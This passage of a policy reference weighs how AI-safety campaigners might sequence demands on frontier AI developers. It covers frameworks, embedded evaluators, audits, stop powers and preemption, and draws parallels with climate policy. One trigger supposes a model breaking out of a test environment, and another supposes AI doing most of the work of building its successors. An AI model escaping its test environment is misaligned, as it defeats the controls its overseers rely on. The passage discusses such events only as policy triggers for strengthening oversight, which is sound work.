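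It is hard to find a change in company conduct that these campaigns caused. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no major lab did. Within eight months, companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House and governments had held the first international AI safety summit. The letter may have made those steps look moderate, but ChatGPT had also just drawn politicians' attention to AI.

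The 2026 delays followed security incidents or the companies' own worries about their models. After Florida filed its motion in September, OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. The company could then tell the judge that no order was necessary.

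## How the ladders compare, and one worked sequence

No campaign has yet won a legal limit on what an American developer may train, but some of the five first demands have left campaigners in a much better position to ask for one than others. The table rates each demand on the five tests for a first demand. It rates the ban as its supporters have proposed it, and the other four as companies have granted them so far.

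| First demand | Can outsiders check it? | Does it leave a hook? | Is it hard to relabel? | Is it hard to withdraw? | What is it worth alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Fair: anyone can read it, but few can tell whether staff follow it | Good: California turned the text into a legal duty | Poor: the company picks the wording | Fair: the company can revise it, but in California it must keep one | Fair: outsiders learn the company's plans and sometimes its worries |
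| Outside testing | Fair: readers see a result but seldom the terms behind it | Good: testers learn what to ask for next | Poor: a few days with one model counts as testing | Poor: the company can let the contract end | Good: testers find flaws that the company can fix |
| Self-set capability threshold | Poor: the company usually runs the test and judges the result | Fair: legislators can copy it, but have so far left out the stopping condition | Poor: one vague part spoils the rest | Poor: Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause | Fair: OpenAI restricted a model that crossed its line |
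| A pause if rivals pause | Poor: there is nothing to check until rivals agree | Fair: companies gain a reason to want verification | Poor: one unwilling rival excuses everyone | Poor: only the company's word holds it | Poor: it may never take effect |
| Ban on superintelligence | Fair: inspectors could count chips but not measure superintelligence | Fair: it may make audits look moderate, though the evidence is thin | Fair: heavy penalties help, but a company can dispute the definition | Good: only a legislature could repeal it | Poor unless it passes, then very high |

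A first demand needs a good hook above all, so frameworks and outside testing are the best places to start. Both are easy to relabel, so the campaign's wording has to compensate. The delay ladder would also work better if campaigners skipped its first rung, the conditional pause. A fixed wait after training, such as Anthropic's 14 days, has a start, an end and computing logs that an evaluator can read, while a conditional pause has none of these until every rival agrees.

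The hooks that worked had exact text, a named enforcer, a right to publish or a date, and the best had several of these. A date alone achieves little, as when signatories of the Seoul commitments missed their deadline. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how AI policy takes shape, suggests asking which later instrument must carry out each commitment. It tested its approach in North Carolina, where every recommendation in the state's AI roadmap has an owner and a date.

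Relabeled demands tend to leave access undefined, let the company judge its own compliance, or include an unlimited exemption. Campaigners can look for these faults by asking who would settle a dispute over what each word means. For example, a company might promise that "we will give independent experts appropriate access, subject to security needs". The company decides who is independent, what access is appropriate and what security requires, so it could do almost anything and still keep the promise.

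### Four questions behind the disagreement about order

Advocates who agree about the danger still disagree about what to ask for first, mostly because they answer four questions differently.

The ladders differ on whether evidence must come before rules. Amodei argued for disclosure first because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules, and Ball would still let standards develop from what auditors learn. *Against AI Half Measures*, a paper by legal scholars, would impose duties immediately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) falls between these positions. It calls for oversight that is based on evidence but also covers risks nobody has observed yet, and it warns that the opportunity to act may not last.

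Legislators can avoid part of this dispute by requiring audits and incident reports, which gather evidence without first requiring agreement on how dangerous the models are. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls this "evidence-seeking" policy. The evidence-first view will look wrong if disclosure laws run for years while the most important evidence keeps coming from elsewhere, as it already has with the Hugging Face attack, which the public learned about from the victim. The rules-first view will look wrong if an early technical standard soon misses the most dangerous models, as Ball expects limits on computing power to do.

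Legislators can also demand too much evidence before they act. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident the leading labs had disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. An official who waited for harm on the scale named in Anthropic's draft bill would not have acted yet.

Advocates also disagree about whether early wins increase or reduce the pressure for further action. Johnston and Christiano think that partial steps can lead to stronger ones. *The Last Vote* (2025), a preprint on governing language models, similarly argues that visible early successes win allies and give regulators practice. Hartzog and Richards expect half measures to satisfy legislators, while Westover and Sheffield fear that such measures will give dangerous work official approval. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct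 with later regulation.

The evidence so far slightly favours Johnston, since Illinois required audits after California had required frameworks. Starting with a strict law also does not prevent a retreat. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado's law dealt mostly with AI used in decisions such as hiring, so it is only a loose parallel. Johnston's view would be much weaker if legislators in California or New York rejected audits because they already had a disclosure law. The opposite view would be harder to defend if California strengthened SB 53 in 2027.

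Whether there is time for several rounds depends on who has to act. *The Last Vote* allows up to two years for its first phase alone, which MIRI's researchers would consider far too slow. Wiblin also thinks there will often be no time to wait for legislation, and concludes that the public and experts need to be able to pressure companies immediately. Companies have moved quickly at times. METR's team had started work at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge. In October, safety advocates described as "viscerally angry" attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and the company soon said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Legislatures take longer. Illinois's audits begin two years after California's disclosure law took effect.

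The argument for several rounds would fail if evaluators reported that AI was doing most of the work of building its successors before any audit law was in force. The argument against them would be weaker if AI capabilities improved much more slowly for a year, or if Congress passed a strong law in its first session under Democratic control.

Advocates also disagree about who should write the standard. Ball would start with the companies' own frameworks, as SB 53 does. The coalition of 20 organisations that wrote to Senate leaders wants the government to be able to set binding standards. Ball's approach would look worse if companies made their frameworks vaguer once the frameworks became enforceable, which anyone can check in METR's archive. The coalition's approach would look worse if an agency kept missing its deadlines or published tests that were already out of date for the newest models.

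*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that open-ended standards, which give regulators discretion, may work better than rules that fix in advance what information triggers action, because AI systems change in ways that are hard to predict. This is a good reason not to write a single benchmark score into a statute. Campaigners still need fixed triggers, so that companies know when to expect the next demand.

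### What climate policy suggests

Governments have spent decades trying to start with modest climate policies and tighten them, so their experience is a useful check on these ladders. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017; later version in *Nature Climate Change*, 2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues studied how Germany and California did this and identified four barriers that an early policy may have to lower before a stricter one can follow. The last column of the table adds the closest equivalents for AI.

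| Barrier | What lowered it in climate policy | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | German subsidies helped to make solar power much cheaper | Shared tests and tools that make audits cheaper |
| Opposition from groups that would lose | Subsidies created renewable-energy companies that lobbied for more | Auditors, insurers and researchers who benefit from oversight |
| Weak institutions | California's air-quality regulator had built up expert staff over decades | Embedded teams and a government testing office that train future inspectors |
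| Free riding by other jurisdictions | California linked its carbon market with Quebec's | Verification among rival companies and with China |

Pahle and colleagues say that showing a sequence worked requires evidence that a barrier existed, that the early policy helped overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. The case for AI ladders doesn't meet this standard yet. Illinois acted after California, but nobody has shown that California's law removed whatever had kept Illinois from acting.

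Later research on climate policy offers some support for the theory. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) studied 15 countries that had put a national price on carbon. In 12 of them, pricing tended to come after all seven other types of climate policy, such as subsidies and efficiency standards. Countries with more policies in place also tended to start with a higher carbon price. The paper does not claim that the earlier policies caused the later ones. Several large emitters had also reached the stage at which others adopted a carbon price but had not adopted one, so starting with milder measures does not guarantee that the strict measure will follow.

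Public opinion is more mixed. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss voters taken just before a 2021 referendum. Among those who thought existing policies had not helped them to live more cleanly, average support on a five-point scale fell from 3.04 to 2.66 as the proposed fuel tax rose from zero to 0.56 francs a litre. Among those who thought the policies had helped, support barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.09. The study shows only a correlation, but it suggests that people accept stricter measures more readily when they have noticed a benefit from earlier ones.

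WashU's *Funding climate action policies* (2020) describes another survey, which asked more than 10,000 people in four countries to compare ways of spreading the cost of climate action over time. They preferred a constant cost to one that started low and rose, although policymakers had generally assumed the opposite. The public would not pay directly for AI audits, but companies may have a similar preference, and some might prefer one demanding law with known costs to a series of escalating requests.

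The comparison between climate policy and AI fails in several places. The first climate policies gave money to people who then had a reason to defend those policies. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends choosing early policies largely to build this kind of support, and Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, would tax carbon only once cleaner alternatives exist. An AI safety framework gives voters nothing they would notice, and companies have no harmless substitute for a frontier model. Audits create some beneficiaries, but the audit industry is tiny compared with the companies it would inspect.

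Solar panels also became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, whereas each new AI model may be harder to test than the last. Countries took an average of 5 to 18 years to move from other policies to a carbon price. On that schedule, AI campaigners would be negotiating over models that have not been built yet.

Climate policy also shows how an early step can get in the way of a later one. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that German renewable-energy companies, which subsidies had helped create, opposed a shift from subsidies to stricter carbon pricing. They also note that exemptions for older sources of pollution have proved hard to remove. An audit law that exempted models already in use, or models used only inside a company, might create the same problem. If legislators have to accept such an exemption, they should give it an expiry date.

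### A proposed ladder

The ladder below is this reference's own proposal for a campaign that starts in January 2027 and seeks binding limits on frontier AI, but would still value smaller gains if it never won those limits. The first three demands are addressed to companies and the last three to legislators.

1. A list of commitments. "By March 1, 2027, we will publish every safety commitment we have made about our frontier models, in its original words. For each one we will state what evidence would show that we kept it, and whether our legally required framework includes it. We will give 30 days' public notice before we remove or weaken any of them."

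2. An embedded evaluator. "By March 31, 2027, an evaluator that has no other business with us will begin checking whether we keep the commitments on our list. It will have the access our senior risk assessors have, including internal messages and private conversations with any employee who agrees to talk. We may redact only trade secrets, personal data, security details and information that could help someone cause mass harm, and we will do so within 14 days. We will not block or delay a finding, and the evaluator may publicly object to any redaction."

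3. A logged wait. "When we finish training a model that beats our best previous model on tests we have named in advance, we will not use it in capability research for 14 days. This includes copies saved during training. Before the wait begins, we will give our evaluator a list of exempt safety projects. We will also give it a log of every research job that uses the model."

4. An audit law. "Each year, and within 30 days of a major release or critical safety incident, an auditor whom the agency assigns shall examine whether a frontier developer has followed its framework. The auditor shall also examine whether the developer's assessment of its risks is sound, including risks from internal use. The auditor shall publish its findings. The developer shall answer each finding within 30 days and correct the problem by a date the agency sets. A levy on all frontier developers shall pay for the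 audits."

5. A power to stop. "If a model has reached a listed capability and the developer has not shown that the required safeguards work, the agency or a state attorney general may order the developer to stop training, using or releasing it. A court shall review the order within ten days. The order shall last until the developer shows that the safeguards work."

6. A legal speed limit. "A frontier developer shall wait 60 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to develop later models. The agency may extend the wait if the developer's safeguards have not kept pace with the model's capabilities."

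The March 31 deadline falls about two weeks after Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI should end. The requirement that the evaluator have no other business with the company would rule out Accenture, but not METR, as Anthropic's evaluator. Sixty days is the shorter end of the range Amodei proposed, so Anthropic would find that limit hard to oppose.

| Rung | Start | Proof of compliance | Trigger for the next demand | Response to refusal |
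|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of commitments | January 2027 | Outsiders compare the list with archived policies | The company publishes the list, or March 1 passes | Publish a list compiled from the archives and invite corrections |
| Embedded evaluator | January 2027 | The evaluator publishes its terms, its access and the number of redactions | The evaluator starts work, or March 31 passes | Ask staff and large customers to press for METR's terms at Anthropic |
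| Logged wait | When the evaluator starts | The evaluator confirms the dates and counts the exemptions | The evaluator has checked two waits, or reports a breach | Publicise that nobody can check the company's pace, and seek the logs through the audit law |
| Audit law | January 2027, in several states and Congress | Auditors publish findings and developers publish dated replies | A developer leaves a serious finding uncorrected, or a model breaks out of a test environment | Try other states, and write audits into state purchasing rules |
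| Power to stop | Draft it now; campaign after the audit-law trigger | Court records and computing logs | An evaluator reports that AI does most of the work of developing new models | Support lawsuits under existing law, and publicise each risk that no official could stop |
| Legal speed limit | After two checked waits, or the stop-power trigger | Inspectors compare training dates with research logs | None; any further step would be a negotiated pause | Seek a longer voluntary wait from each company |

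The campaign should pursue the list, the evaluator and the audit law together from January, because a legislature needs far longer to act than a company. If campaigners waited to see how the evaluators did before drafting a law, they could lose a legislative session. The voluntary rungs would support the law by producing findings that legislators can cite. Developers who already had evaluators would also lose less by accepting audits. The logged wait similarly prepares for the speed limit.

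The new Congress makes federal action more likely, but far from certain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law President Trump opposed would need the support of at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. States may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Letting state attorneys general seek a stop order would be more useful if more of them were willing to do so.

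The campaign should publish the whole ladder at the start and promise each company that, if it meets a demand, the campaign will say so publicly and will not press it for the next one until the trigger occurs. This addresses the worry that every concession invites another demand. It also follows the advice Johnston and one of his critics settled on in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, to praise the partial step and then push harder. The campaign should state that the promise does not cover legislation. Otherwise, a company could fairly accuse the campaign of bad faith when it lobbied for audits.

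Most of the triggers are events outsiders can observe, such as a missed deadline or a published finding. If a trigger depended on the company calling an event a serious incident, the company would have a reason to call it something else. The trigger for the speed limit is the weakest, because there is no agreed way to measure "most of the work". Evaluators would need to choose a measure before a company got close to that threshold.

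### If a company controls what evaluators publish

Suppose in March 2027 a developer gives six researchers offices, laptops and access to its internal messages, but requires its approval for everything they publish. It announces that it has accepted embedded evaluation. This does not meet the second rung, whose wording forbids the company from blocking a finding. The campaign should welcome the access, say that the demand has not been met, and compare the company's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

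It should also ask for a fallback: the evaluator may announce that the company blocked a finding, without revealing what the finding was. The look-alike rule shows how much this could help. In the earlier example, honest compliance cost 10 units, and blocking half of the evaluator's findings cut the expected cost of faking to 7.4. The chance of a blocked finding was 45%, so if announcing one costs the company x units, the expected cost of faking becomes

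7.4 + 0.45 × x,

which is more than 10 when x is above about 5.8. So the announcement only has to do about half as much damage as a published finding, which cost 12. It would do less if companies often blocked harmless material, because readers would stop treating a blocked finding as a warning. This is why the wording limits redactions to a few categories.

The fallback still depends on evaluators being willing to annoy the companies that host them, and METR and Redwood have admitted to some caution about that. If every evaluator accepted company control, the voluntary half of the ladder would stall at the second rung. The audit law would avoid this problem because the agency would assign the auditor, and the company could not refuse to have it back. This is another reason to start on the law in January instead of waiting for the voluntary agreements to succeed.

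### If a federal law displaces state audit rules

The bill most likely to do this is the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Representative Trahan published an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. But she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

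If the original version passed, states could not pass new audit laws. Illinois's existing law might also be in doubt, because its audits do not start until 2028 and a developer could argue that the obligation is new. The three-year ban in an earlier House draft went further and would have stopped states from enforcing their existing laws as well as writing new ones, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

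The ladder would lose its fourth rung in the states but keep the first three, because a company could still make voluntary promises. The bill would also let states keep setting their own purchasing rules, so a state could refuse to buy AI from a developer that had not accepted an independent audit. States would also keep their generally applicable laws, which should include the kind of consumer-protection law California is using against OpenAI. Neither tool replaces a legal duty to submit to audits, because a developer with few government customers could ignore the purchasing rules, and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

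Under floor preemption, much would depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require auditors to be more independent than federal law does but require audits less often, and a developer could sue over which matters more. Campaigners should ask for the bill to define the term: "A state requirement is more protective if it adds a duty, covers more developers or sets an earlier deadline, even if it is weaker in another respect." They should also ask that state audit laws stay in force until federal audits begin.

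The bill could leave another gap because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's June framework. If the ban on state rules also applied to smaller developers, a company just below the bill's threshold would face neither federal nor new state audits. The bill should therefore displace state rules only for the developers it covers.

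Industry groups argue that a single national standard would avoid a costly patchwork of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is weak evidence of the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

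Car emissions law is a better model for Congress. According to Pahle and colleagues, federal law lets California seek permission to set stricter standards than the national ones, and lets other states adopt California's. This has repeatedly led to tighter federal standards. A federal floor for AI could work the same way, with Illinois or California trying stronger audits first. Campaigners can also quote Anthropic's June call for a "rigorous" federal law before any preemption, reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

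### The order for someone who would start with a ban

Someone who accepts the ban-first premises, especially that nothing short of a halt works, should reverse much of this ladder. They would start by demanding a ban and a power to stop training, and would treat the 60-day speed limit as a partial settlement. They would accept an audit law only if it let a regulator refuse permission to train, and would leave the list of commitments and the 14-day wait to other groups, because companies could present both as progress. Embedded evaluators would still be worth supporting, since their findings could strengthen the case for a ban.

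They would also add a demand that this ladder lacks, because nobody can enforce a ban without knowing who has the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends that governments start coordinating now on standards for chip registries and on rules requiring computing providers to identify their customers. It warns against mandating verification tools that still need research, because unenforceable laws damage regulators' credibility. The first version of a ban should therefore rely on tools that inspectors already have, while governments fund research on better ones.

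The triggers would lead supporters to reduce their demands. For example, if no committee had held a hearing on the Sanders and Casar bill by the end of June 2027, its supporters could offer to drop the permanent ban and keep the pause and the new agency. They would refuse preemption at every stage, because a settlement that removed state powers would make a second attempt harder.

Someone who accepts only the premise that time is short has less reason to change the order of the demands, because companies can act within weeks, while a ban would probably take years to negotiate and enforce. That person should start with the same demands, set earlier deadlines, and campaign from the first day for the power to stop instead of waiting for a trigger.
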